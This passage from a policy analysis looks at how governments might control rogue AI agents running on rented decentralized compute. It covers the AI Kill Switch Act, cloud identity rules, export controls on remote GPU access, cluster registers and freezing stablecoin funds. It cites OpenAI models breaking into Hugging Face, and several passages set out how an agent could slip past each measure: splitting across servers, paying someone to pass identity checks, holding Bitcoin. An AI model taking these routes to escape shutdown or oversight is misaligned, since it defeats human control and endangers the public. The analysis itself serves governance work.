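Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to stop those systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day. Representative Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current term ends.

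The bill would do little about an agent on a decentralized network. It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, and it covers operators that offer such a system to others only if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Customers spent $3.15 million on all of Akash in 2025. A developer that published a model's weights might be covered, but an order to that developer wouldn't stop copies on other people's machines.

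Another objection concerns who would decide to shut a model down. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, notes that the Trump administration would make that decision. People who build agents to resist censorship would presumably object to any government having this power.

### Asking customers who they are

If hosts knew who their customers were, investigators could trace a harmful workload to a person. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, as companies in some other industries already must. The rule would also have let the department restrict foreign hackers' access to American cloud services.

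AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not finalized in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a March 2025 copy. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the rule implemented two executive orders, one on hacking from 2021 and one on AI from 2023. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, removing part of the rule's legal basis.

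Even if the government revived the rule, small hosts would struggle to comply. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists internal and outside audits, government approval of each company's identity program, and civil and criminal penalties. Amazon can afford to comply, but a household that rents out one graphics card through Homenode can't, so it would either leave the network or ignore the rule.

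The privacy risk would also be higher than on an ordinary cloud, because a customer who tried several hosts might have to give a copy of a passport to each of these strangers. A network could reduce the risk by having one trusted service check customers and mark their accounts as verified, without telling hosts who they are. But that service would become a central point of control, which many users joined the network to avoid.

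Identity checks also depend on the customer telling the truth. The 2024 rule would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help hackers. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), written on behalf of cloud and hosting companies, argued that the companies should be able to rely on customers' own statements about their models. This would cost the companies little, but a malicious customer could lie. An agent could also pay a person to pass an identity check and then use that person's account.

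Identity checks at the big cloud companies alone would push agents toward networks like Akash. If Akash's hosts also asked for identification, an agent could try a small cloud company abroad. The checks would burden honest customers immediately, but might not improve safety until nearly every seller required them.

### Controlling rented chips through export law

The United States recently issued a rule to regulate computing power rented over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 the government had treated cloud computing as outside its export controls. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in another country. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to close this gap.

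The BIS interim final rule requires anyone who exports advanced chips or transfers them abroad to get a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Data centers that share resources and balance work as a unified whole count together toward the threshold.

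All of Akash had 249 GPUs in June, so it would fall below the threshold even if its hosts counted as one data center and every customer were Chinese. An agent with no known owner also has no headquarters. But the rule shows that the government can attach conditions to a chip that affect who may use it remotely, even after it has left the country. A later rule could require hosts with certain chips to refuse anonymous customers. It would work only where the government could find out who had the chips, and hosts abroad would have to pay for the identity checks.

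### Registering large clusters

With a register of AI hardware, authorities would know which hosts could run a large model. The most restrictive proposal Rahman considers would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman simulates developers who train models in secret, but the results also suggest which agents a register would catch.

The study finds a loophole in thresholds that count only computing speed. Fifty A100s are slightly slower in total than 16 H100s but have over three times the memory. Rahman therefore recommends also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory that data-center GPUs use. This would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10²⁵ calculations by about 50%.

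The memory rule would matter for agents too. K3.1 Pro fits on 18 A100s, which have 1,440 gigabytes of memory but less combined speed than six H100s. A threshold based on speed alone would miss them, but the memory rule would require the host to register.

Most other agents would escape controls based on Rahman's threshold. Amazon's Ergo fits on one server with eight H100s, a size Rahman deliberately exempts to spare ordinary researchers and businesses. An agent could also split K3.1 Pro across three such servers at different sites, though the model would run more slowly.

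Rahman rates several other ways of catching secret training. Monitoring internet traffic gets the lowest rating, because most traffic is encrypted and developers can disguise its pattern. A register of chips gets the highest rating against private groups if the chips can also prove where they are. A chip would do this by answering a signed challenge from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Current chips don't have this feature.

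Rewards for whistleblowers also rate highly against private groups, since secret training at hundreds of sites takes a large staff. This advantage mostly disappears with an agent that rents machines, because it has no staff of its own. But a reward could still give hosts a reason to look for agents, if reporting one earned them more than renting to it. The US securities regulator, for example, pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. No such program covers agents yet, though the US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling.

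### Duties on hosts and control of the money

European law already gives the authorities some power over hosts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores customers' information must provide an easy way to report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it learns of such content and doesn't act quickly. The law was written mainly for posts and files, so its application to an agent that commits fraud is less clear. It also forbids governments from making hosts monitor everything their customers do, which protects privacy but leaves it to victims to notice the agent.

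Gateways, such as the web pages where people rent machines, are easier to regulate than hosts because there are fewer gateways and companies usually run them. But as with Tornado Cash, blocking access at gateways would mostly stop casual users, including many people who launch agents without much thought.

A law could require every host to use a shared blocklist, but somebody would have to decide what goes on it. A mistake could shut an honest business out of the whole network, and a government could add its critics to the list.

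Freezing money has the strongest legal basis of these measures. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in 2025, requires issuers of dollar-backed tokens to have the technical ability to freeze them under a lawful order, and takes effect by 18 January 2027. One order can stop every copy of an agent that depends on the same wallet, even if authorities can't find the hosts. The agent could avoid this by holding Bitcoin, which has no issuer, but it might then have trouble paying sellers that want dollars.

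### What is technically ready

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate how close various controls are to being usable. Like Rahman, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to advanced AI development, so they have thought more than most people about measures that others would consider extreme.

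They see no technical obstacles to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers or limiting the release of powerful open-weight models. They give their lowest rating, which means that no working prototype exists, to controls built into chips, software that monitors workloads and restrictions on consumer computers. The controls that are ready would therefore work best on professional data centers, which have made up most of Akash's hosts so far. If Homenode succeeds, more agents will run on home machines, which these controls can't reach.

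Barnett and colleagues also list the option of moving AI hardware into a small number of registered data centers, which would largely remove the problem. They rate this as needing significant work but technically possible. It would end GPU rental on decentralized networks for honest customers as well as agents, and give enormous power to the governments and companies that controlled those data centers.

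They hope such a system could exempt ordinary people's computers, unless capable models had already spread or dangerous AI needed very little hardware. That exemption may be hard to keep if an agent running on a single gaming card becomes as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 is today.
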